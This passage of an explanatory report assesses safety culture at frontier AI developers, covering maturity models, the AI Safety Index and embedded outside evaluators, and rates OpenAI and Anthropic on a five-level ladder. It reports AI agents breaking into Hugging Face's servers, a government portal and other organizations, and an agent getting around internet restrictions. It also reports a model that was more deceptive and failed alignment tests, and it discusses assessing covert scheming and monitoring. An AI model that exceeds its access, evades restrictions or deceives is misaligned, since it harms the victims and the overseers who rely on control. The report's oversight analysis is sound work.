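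There is also no published evidence that organizations with higher grades on these models have fewer AI incidents. Dotan and colleagues deliberately leave results out of their model, partly because organizations may reasonably define fairness in different ways. They admit that, therefore, a company could look mature and still do harm. Reuel and colleagues ask whether companies track incidents, but not how many they have had.

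In McKinsey's survey, about 8 per cent of organizations reported an incident, roughly the same share as the year before, while the average grade rose. This is weak evidence against a link between higher grades and fewer incidents, because companies were also using more AI and better-run ones may notice more of their incidents. McKinsey's account of the survey does not compare the incident rates of organizations with high and low grades.

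Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because eight per cent of 500 is only about 40 organizations. If 250 organizations with high grades reported 15 incidents and 250 with low grades reported 25, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if grades had no effect.

Without evidence that assessors agree on ratings or that higher-rated organizations have fewer incidents, the models are useful mainly for prompting discussion. The *RAI Maturity Model* page from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, suggests that an assessment could support certifying an organization's ability to manage AI responsibly. The Dutch experience with safety certificates suggests that many companies would then work on their paperwork first.

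### Companies that train frontier models

A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, could score very well on all of these scales because it probably has specialists, written policies, red teams and published descriptions of its models. A reader would learn little from that score about the developer's most serious hazards.

An ordinary company mainly risks harming people through a particular use of AI, for example when a lender wrongly rejects applicants. A frontier model may also give someone serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or act against its developer's instructions. The survey by Reuel and colleagues lists 13 kinds of risk, including "societal risks" such as national security, but does not list dangerous capabilities or loss of control separately. Dotan and colleagues wanted a maturity model that covers every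 AI system, and preferred the NIST framework to the European Union's AI Act partly because many of the Act's rules apply only to high-risk systems. That choice makes their maturity model useful to more companies but less informative about the most dangerous systems.

AI systems also differ in when they can cause harm. At the top level of Microsoft's leadership dimension, a company does not release a product until it has dealt with at least the major known risks. This is a sensible rule for the supplier of the triage system, but a frontier developer may not know what a new model can do until it has tested it thoroughly, and the model could cause harm before release, while staff are testing it or using it internally.

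At a lender, a completed risk assessment and a named person in charge are fair signs of good management, because the hazards are familiar and somebody can count the wrong decisions. They are weaker evidence at a frontier developer, where it matters more whether the tests were good enough to find a dangerous ability, whether the safeguards held when skilled people attacked them, and what the company did when a test went badly. In Reuel and colleagues' survey, a company gets full marks for requiring red teaming on every relevant model, whatever the red team finds. A year without incidents is also poor evidence of safety, as it is at a nuclear plant.

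Other companies depend on these answers. In the survey, 88 per cent of organizations thought developers of foundation models, the general models that others build products on, should deal with the risks of generative AI. If the hospital's triage system ran on such a model, its managers would be relying on a company outside their own assessment. Several outside groups now rate frontier developers on separate criteria, but a hospital that asked its supplier for a maturity grade would probably get a grade for the supplier's policies.

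## Ratings of safety practice at frontier AI developers

Outside experts rate the safety practices of companies that train frontier AI models, and customers such as hospitals can look up these ratings. The ratings place developers on a scale from worse to better, but they are not maturity models in the strict sense, because none of the experts claims that developers progress through a series of stages. The experts work mostly from what the companies publish, and safety culture is a small part of what they grade.

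### The AI Safety Index

The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition is the index's fourth. Institute staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey of the companies. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, and governance and accountability.

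Seven outside experts then read the evidence in their own fields and gave each company a letter grade for each domain. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford. The institute converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0), averages the experts' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

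| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Governance domain | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | No |
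| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | No |

Letter grades make some changes look larger than they are. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed its old grade by 0.02. If five reviewers graded a domain, two of them could have kept OpenAI at a C+ by each grading it one step higher in that domain. Part of the change since 2025 may come from the method, because the institute added indicators for military use and the handling of safety incidents, and one reviewer was new. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how closely the reviewers agreed.

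Averaging also hides weak domains. Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, is the industry's weakest domain. If the institute followed the Dutch rule and graded each company by its weakest domain, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six companies would fail.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, though Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit, and taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. xAI, which had always answered before, did not answer this time and fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, so not answering is unlikely to explain the whole fall. The institute acknowledges that it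 has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official company reports are true.

### How much culture counts in the Index

One indicator in the governance domain deals directly with culture. It covers whether employees feel they can safely report concerns about AI safety. Reviewers judge this by looking beyond company documents to how leaders behave, what third parties have found and what happened in past cases. For example, they thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute advised Meta to "align culture with policy".

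Reviewers choose how to weight the indicators within a domain. If they weight the four governance indicators equally, a company whose reporting culture improved from the lowest possible grade to an A would raise its governance score by 1.0 and its overall score by about 0.17. Adding 0.17 to OpenAI's overall score would still leave it behind Anthropic. The safety frameworks domain also partly considers culture, but reviewers there judge published policies. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its focus on documentable practices may undervalue factors such as safety culture.

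Evidence about reporting culture also depends on disputes becoming public, as they did at Meta, where reviewers could see how the company treated people who spoke out. A company whose staff are too frightened to speak up leaves no such record, much like the invented Dutch contractor whose workers reported only four near misses a year. The institute did at least notice this gap at Z.ai, where it found no clear whistleblowing channel and asked for one even though nobody had reported an incident.

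Some of the reviewers' other advice comes closer to Westrum's question of what happens to bad news. They want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. They also could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without senior executives' agreement. An engineer's warning is less useful if it can reach only people who want to ship the product. But these are questions about formal powers, and a group with the power to stop a release may never use it.

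### Grading the published frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that specializes in AI risk management, rates only frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. It ranks the frameworks on its ratings site, which it updated in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute. The fullest account of such a grading is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a paper by SaferAI researchers.

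The researchers graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they give the supporting passage from the framework, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. Readers who disagree with a score can therefore identify the evidence or reasoning they dispute, which is more than the Index or most safety culture ladders offer. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best practice in any of the frameworks on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so the companies could do much better by adopting practices that others already have.

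Risk culture is one of six parts of the researchers' governance dimension, alongside decision-making, challenge to decisions, audit, board oversight and transparency. The researchers score all six on what is written in each company's framework. For having an executive in charge of risk, Anthropic got 75 per cent because its framework describes the role in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each got 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role without describing it, and the median score was zero. A company with an excellent chief risk officer could therefore score zero if its framework does not mention the role.

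Grading developers only on their frameworks causes a minor problem when a framework omits an officer, since the company could add a paragraph that would be easy to check. The problem is more serious for culture. Suppose one developer's framework says that leaders welcome challenge and staff may raise concerns without fear, but last year three of its researchers objected to a release and all three lost their projects. Suppose a second developer's framework does not mention culture, but its engineers have twice delayed a launch because a test result worried them, and their managers thanked them. A grader who reads only the frameworks would give the first developer the higher culture score, because only its framework has a passage to quote.

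Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that their grades measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. They think current frameworks work better as tools for companies to develop their own risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account, because so many of the commitments leave companies room to decide later. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often qualify commitments about the most important decisions, including whether to pause development.

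Published safety frameworks still matter, for two reasons. First, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, and a public rating that rewards specific commitments counteracts that incentive. Second, anyone who keeps the old versions of a framework, including graders, can see how it has changed. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and the Index reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they came close to their red lines. Rasmussen described companies drifting towards the limit of safe operation while their rules stayed the same, but at these companies the written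 rules have changed too.

Anthropic comes first in both gradings, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The institute's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, though the institute's own reviewers assign the grades. If SaferAI's criteria reward good writing, companies that write well will have an advantage in both ratings.

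### A legal standard for risk culture

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture", in which the people responsible for severe risks take a reasoned and balanced approach to them. The Code gives seven examples of indicators of such a culture. The right-hand column of the table suggests what an outsider would need in order to check each one.

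| Indicator in the Code | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's framework to staff | Staff accounts of what leaders say and do |
| Staff can question and challenge decisions about severe risks | Records of objections and what became of them |
| Incentives and independence discourage staff who assess risks from taking too many | Rules on pay and promotion, and who applies them |
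| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | The results, broken down by team |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports | Numbers of reports, replies and changes |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | The policy and the yearly notice |
| The company does not retaliate against workers who take information about severe risks to the authorities | What happened afterwards to those who did |

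Only the whistleblower notice is easy to check from documents a company would willingly publish. The survey and the reporting channels would provide some of the best evidence about culture that a graded ladder could use. But the Code sets no levels, and its indicators are only examples, so a company does not have to reach any particular figure.

The survey is a safety climate questionnaire and has the same weaknesses as those used in other industries. A good overall result can also hide a bad one in the group where it matters most. Suppose a developer has 1,000 staff, 50 of whom test models for dangerous abilities. If 20 of those 50 and 40 of the other 950 are afraid to raise concerns, the company can truthfully report that 94 per cent of its staff are comfortable doing so, even though the figure is only 60 per cent among the testers, who are the most likely to find a serious problem.

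*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter arrangement, in which a developer would have to show a regulator that its activities keep certain risks below a set threshold before going ahead. Some of the evidence would be technical, such as test results. The rest would concern how the organization works, including its information security, emergency readiness and safety culture, which independent assessors would examine. David Krueger, a co-author, now sits on the Index's panel.

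Their proposal addresses the main weakness of the published ratings, which is that the company is the only source on its own culture. It would also shift the burden of proof to the developer, which would have to produce evidence of a good culture. At present, reviewers have little basis for criticizing a company if they find no evidence of a bad one. However, a regulator would then be basing a decision on a culture assessment, and neither the safety ladders nor the climate questionnaires have been shown to be adequate for that purpose. A developer that needed a good result to release a model would have at least as strong a motive to prepare its staff for the assessment as a contractor that needs level 3 to keep its contract.

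### Assessors inside the companies

Assessing a company's culture properly requires seeing how it works from day to day, and since September 2026 developers have begun to give outsiders that access. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to follow decisions about building and releasing models, speak directly to employees, and check that the company keeps its safety commitments.

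This description comes closer to covering safety culture than any of OpenAI's agreements do. The work it lists for Accenture is narrower and consists of testing models and safeguards. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. Accenture also sells advice on responsible AI.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started to receive this access. Six METR researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model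 architecture.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares the arrangements at the two companies.

| Company | Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions in defined categories. |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | It needs Anthropic's approval to publish. |
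| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it meets. |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | The scope is narrower than METR proposed. |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It meets only researchers whom OpenAI has approved, and cannot publish results on internal-only models. |
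| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. |

The material OpenAI offers its four assessors includes "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These discussions are meant to help the assessors understand the models. No assessor has the job of finding out whether staff feel able to object to a release. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI at about the same time, alleged that its internal culture puts growth ahead of safety. None of these assessments would test that allegation.

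Critics also say that OpenAI has not kept the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give assessors employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI can approve both the members of the assessors' teams and the staff they interview. The assessors are serious organizations, and their work may well reveal problems in the models. But for assessing culture, the choice of interviewees matters more than almost anything else. An assessor who doubts an engineer's account of a training run can check the logs, but one who suspects that the interviewees were chosen because they are contented can only interview other people.

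A second difficulty is that Apollo's researchers may publish what they learn from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If an engineer told them that her manager had asked her to stop testing a model after the first bad result, nothing in the model's records would show this, so publication would depend on OpenAI confirming it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer had said. The rule sensibly stops an assessor from publishing one unhappy person's story as fact, but in a study of culture it would remove much of the most useful evidence.

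Anthropic's terms would suit such a study better, because METR may publish its findings without permission and may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But in an early report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to prevent confidential information from helping other developers move faster.

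Findings about safety culture would rarely give competitors technical information. A competitor gains nothing technical from learning, for example, that a safety team's objections went unanswered for a month. A culture assessment does need to protect the employees who speak to the assessors, which requires interviews that their managers neither arrange nor attend. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. The story also reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

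Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The evaluators have similar access but less authority, since a bank cannot choose its examiners or dismiss them. METR and Apollo work inside these companies by agreement and have no legal powers like those of Britain's rail inspectors. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, but it also says nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation.

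Within these limits, assessors could examine culture much as they already examine models. Apollo Research builds its assessments around specific claims, such as that training did not give a model a reason to subvert its developers, and looks for evidence against each one. A developer could make a similar claim about its staff, for example that everyone who objected to a release in the past year got a written answer and kept their role. An assessor with access to internal messages and personnel records could count the objections, check the answers and interview the people who objected.

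## Placing OpenAI and Anthropic on the five-level ladder

Nobody appears to have published a grade for an AI developer based on an established safety culture tool, such as the Hearts and Minds score sheet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for how outsiders should assess AI developers, comes closest to proposing one. A footnote describes the progression from pathological to generative cultures and recommends that auditors check whether a company looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident, but it does not grade any company.

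An apparently machine-written page by the EA Crux Project lists the five levels but rates four developers with labels that are not on the ladder: Anthropic is "Strong by design", Google DeepMind "Moderate-Strong", OpenAI "Under pressure" and Meta "Capability-focused". The page cites no interviews, surveys or visits. Its staff figures are also doubtful. It estimates that OpenAI has 30 to 50 safety staff, or 5 to 10 per cent of its workforce, which implies a company of 300 to 1,000 people, but OpenAI had outgrown that size well before 2026.

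Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (2026) describes OpenAI as having a "reactive approach to safety". The word "reactive" matches the name of level 2, but the phrase is a journalist's summary of a former employee's essay, not a rating on the ladder.

Anyone can still try to place the two companies using the public record, as long as they show their steps. Hudson and Parker's group wrote the ladder for oil companies, and the table adapts it to four aspects of an AI developer. Its wording is a paraphrase, not an official score sheet, so another assessor could fill in the cells differently.

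| Level | Incident reporting | Response to incidents | Standing of safety staff | Safety and commercial aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pathological | People hide incidents, and managers tell outsiders only what the law demands. | Managers find someone to blame. | People who bring bad news suffer for it. | Safety is a cost to avoid. |
| 2. Reactive | Managers admit problems when they have to. | The company does a lot, mostly to prevent the same accident. | Managers listen to safety staff after an accident. | Safety comes first after an accident, until the next deadline. |
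| 3. Calculative | The company collects many reports and acts on few. | Staff follow a set procedure and add controls. | Safety staff run tests and write reports, and managers decide. | Managers weigh safety against cost and competition. |
| 4. Proactive | Managers go looking for trouble and tell the people it affects. | Investigators look for underlying causes, including managers' decisions. | Safety staff can change plans before anything goes wrong. | The company accepts delays to remove hazards it has found. |
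| 5. Generative | Everyone reports, including on their own mistakes. | Teams share lessons at once, inside and outside the company. | Whoever knows the hazard best can stop the work. | People see no conflict between the two. |

### Incident reporting

In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, hundreds of its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI did, which rules out the generative level for OpenAI and fits the reactive one.

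OpenAI's later conduct fits a higher level. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examine internal records of the attack. OpenAI has also been reviewing its agents' activity in recent months and notifying the organizations they affected. A company that wanted to hide its incidents would be unlikely to do either. But some of those organizations were told late. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Australian officials said an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to a government health statistics portal in June, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained in September that OpenAI "took way too long to inform the Government".

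Anthropic has a similar record. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest test was at least three months old by then, which looks reactive. The disclosure came ten days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI's accident led Anthropic to check its own tests, that would count in Anthropic's favour, because a purely reactive company waits for an accident of its own.

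### Response to incidents

Both companies stopped some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

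OpenAI stopped again in late September, pausing most work on its most capable models until it was confident that it had more safeguards. Press Trust of India linked this pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions in a training run on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The pause would put OpenAI close to the proactive level if it was a response to the small breach in its own training run, but at the reactive level if OpenAI stopped because old incidents had reached the newspapers.

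Whatever the trigger, agents had again gone where they should not, less than a month after OpenAI resumed its largest run. According to the IAEA's guide for nuclear plants, a recurring problem is a sign that its cause was misidentified. This is a reason to place OpenAI lower on this dimension. However, models also became more capable during the summer, so a repair that would have been enough in July may not have been enough in September.

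OpenAI's general answer to its critics, as a spokesperson put it in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, is that "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." That is true of 2026, but a company's place on the ladder also depends on when it notices that it needs to slow down. On the public record, OpenAI and Anthropic both made their largest changes after their models had broken into other organizations.

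### Standing of safety staff

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and the three disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as adding, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied having shared the company's intellectual property. Wang had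 accidentally opened a sensitive email, and she reported this to an executive, according to a letter the three later published.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and agreed with the researchers about monitoring and outside assessment (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the note in full). It did not say what the breach was. Companies often keep such matters private, which may protect the researchers as well as OpenAI, but it means outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

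If the researchers are right, the case belongs at the pathological level, where people who bring bad news suffer for it. If OpenAI is right, it enforced an existing rule, which any company at the calculative level or above might do. Either way, colleagues saw three people who had worked closely with outside safety organizations leave on one day and got no full explanation. That could discourage them from reporting concerns, as one colleague's warning discouraged a healthcare assistant on the invented hospital ward.

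The researchers' letter is also evidence that OpenAI used to have a better culture. They wrote that staff had been able to disagree openly and that the company had encouraged them to consult outside experts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Before his dismissal, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he could say so, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. An assessor who interviewed him in September might have chosen level 4. One of the researchers' fears has not come true, at least in its plainest form, because OpenAI signed its agreement with METR in November.

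Anthropic has had no comparable public dispute, but some of its safety staff have left with a warning. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports. He also felt "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). He gave no example, so it is unclear whether a manager had overruled him or he meant something milder.

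Jacob Coxon's departure in September got much more attention. He left Anthropic with a public warning about the pace of AI development, and thezvi credits him with prompting other insiders to speak out. His departure is weak evidence about Anthropic's culture, because KJZZ reports that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents contributed to his decision. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the whole industry slow down. This addresses Coxon's worry but doesn't show how managers treated him while he was there.

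The number of safety staff is a poor guide to where OpenAI and Anthropic stand on Hudson's ladder, though it would be easy to compare. Olson (2026), in the March column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, but a small safety department can appear at either end of the ladder.

### Robinson's essay and iterative deployment

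In "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, David Robinson explained why he had just resigned from the company. During his three and a half years there, he led the drafting of the current version of its frontier safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches.

Robinson criticizes iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. He calls this trial and error and argues that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures get bigger as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He traces the practice to a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

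He wants AI companies to use the safety expertise of other industries. He also says that before companies build much more capable systems, researchers need new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. He wants developers to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow planning. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial stability. He may have missed a few in so large a company, but the person who oversaw the safety reports would probably have met any who had much influence.

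Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, publicly called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct" and described Robinson as sober and not ideological. He wrote that practices that worked for 2025 models are not enough to prevent serious incidents now, and that every developer has to improve. thezvi, who reproduces the reply, is harsher. He thinks Robinson is asking for what the industry needed six months earlier, and that even a culture as careful as a good airline's would not be enough for systems far more capable than people.

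Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, regretted helping to spread the term "iterative deployment" because it had given "license to sloppiness". He still thinks companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way, but he objects to releasing products with flaws they already know about. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the practice had been a great success. He argued that if the industry has now learned that it is too dangerous to scale much further, it learned this through iterative deployment.

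Brundage's distinction is useful for placing a company on the ladder. A company that releases a system cautiously to find unknown problems is proactive, while one that ships known flaws and fixes them after complaints is reactive. Both would call their approach iterative deployment. To tell which description fits OpenAI, an assessor would need a list of the problems known at each launch, which Robinson's essay, as reported, does not include.

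Robinson's preferred model also falls below the top of the ladder, since detailed procedures like an airline's count as calculative on Hudson's grid. An AI developer with few rules and confident, independent engineers might even describe itself as generative. Robinson is asking for the approach that Vincent and Amalberti call ultra-safe, which works best where engineers already know how their equipment fails. His second demand, for new science, implies that AI developers do not know this yet.

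### Safety and commercial aims

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reportedly said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend, and had been more deceptive. These details come from *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, on the small regional site Voice of Sikkim, but Reuters also reported the cancellation. Giving up a flagship release over a bad test result is the best single piece of evidence for placing OpenAI high on the ladder, because it suggests that safety staff's findings could still change a commercial plan.

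The company released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day. Robinson would see this as part of the sprint "from one launch to the next" that he complained about. But if Sol had passed the tests that Astra failed, releasing it was reasonable. Another employee, research scientist Zoë Hitzig, resigned from OpenAI in February over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew reports that she worried the company would abandon its promises about advertisements under commercial pressure.

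For Anthropic, the main evidence is its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, according to Semafor and Transformer, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats such changes as a sign that the industry's voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

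The argument for the new condition is that a developer that stops alone lets rivals who may be less careful get ahead. On the ladder this is a calculative argument, because it weighs safety against competition. It is also hard to refute, since a competitor will nearly always be close behind. Amodei's September proposal that everyone slow down together is at least consistent with this argument. A harsher assessor would choose level 2, on the grounds that Anthropic kept the pledge only until competition made it difficult to keep.

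### The same fact at two levels

The table collects the main facts, with a low and a high reading of each.

| Fact | Low reading | High reading | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in the summer | Reactive: break-ins prompted the pauses. | Proactive: the companies gave up weeks of work to fix their controls. | Whether they had a rule for pausing before the break-ins |
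| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Reactive: the press and politicians were watching. | Proactive: test results stopped a release before it did harm. | What OpenAI did about similar results for earlier models |
| OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers | Pathological: it punished people for bringing bad news. | Calculative: it enforced its rules on sensitive information. | The written grounds, and its treatment of others who broke the same rules |
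| Achiam agreed with Robinson in public | Calculative: people can talk, and little follows. | Proactive: staff discuss the company's failings openly. | What OpenAI changed afterwards |
| Anthropic disclosed three break-ins | Reactive: the disclosure came months after the first tests. | Proactive: it published the news itself. | When its staff first knew |
| Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | Reactive: safety gave way to competition. | Calculative: managers weighed the benefit of a pause against the cost of falling behind. | What it does when a model next fails an important test |

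Together with the companies' records on incident reporting, these readings place OpenAI between levels 2 and 4 on three dimensions, and between levels 1 and 4 on the standing of safety staff. Anthropic is between levels 2 and 4 on incident reporting and response to incidents, and between levels 2 and 3 on safety and commercial aims. The departures of Sharma and Coxon do not provide enough evidence for a range on the standing of its safety staff. If the weakest dimension sets the overall grade, as in the Dutch certificates, OpenAI is between levels 1 and 4, and Anthropic, on the three dimensions with enough evidence, is between levels 2 and 3. OpenAI's range starts lower because of the three dismissals, which the company has not explained in detail, and Anthropic's ends lower because of the dropped pledge. Because the ranges overlap, the public record does not show which company belongs higher.

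Some of these ranges are more uncertain than others. For response to incidents, the low end of the range has better support at both companies because the order of events is on record. For incident reporting, both have looked better than reactive since the summer, because they have since published news that embarrassed them. On the other two dimensions, an assessor would have to leave the cell blank or ask for interviews.

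### What distorts the record

Companies that disclose more look worse. Suppose two developers each had 12 break-ins by their agents last year. One searches its logs, finds 9 and publishes them all. The other does not search, hears about 2 from the victims and publishes those. A reader who counts incidents will think the first company is four and a half times as dangerous. OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity will keep producing bad news as long as the company does it properly. For a developer such as DeepSeek, which did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, most cells in these tables would be empty. Resignation essays have the same problem, since people write them at companies where they expect not to be punished for it.

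The people who speak in public are also a small and unusual part of the staff. Wang estimated that the 1,386 signatures on a petition to slow AI development, hers included, came to about 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier developers. Even if she is right, an assessor knows little about the rest. According to thezvi, Anthropic's culture shows most clearly among its technical staff, while many others there believe that the company will muddle through because it is better run than its rivals. He is an outspoken advocate of slowing down and is relying on his own conversations, so this is only an impression. If it is accurate, a single level for Anthropic would not describe either group well.

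A third difficulty is that there is no injury rate to check the levels against. The recordable injury rate works because companies agree on what an injury is and count the hours worked. AI developers have no shared definition of an incident and do not publish how many hours their agents run. Suppose one developer detects 6 break-ins in 300 million agent-hours and another detects 2 in 50 million. The second has fewer break-ins but twice the rate, at 0.04 per million hours against 0.02. If the first detects 80 per cent of its break-ins and the second 40 per cent, the true rates are 0.025 and 0.1, so the second developer's rate is four times as high. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual break-in counts, agent-hours or detection rates.

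Even a good incident rate would be hard to use as a test of culture while the models keep changing. Achiam's reply implies that a developer could keep the same habits from one year to the next and have more serious incidents because its models can do more. Its culture would stay at the same level of the ladder but become less adequate.

### Whether a developer can install a safety culture

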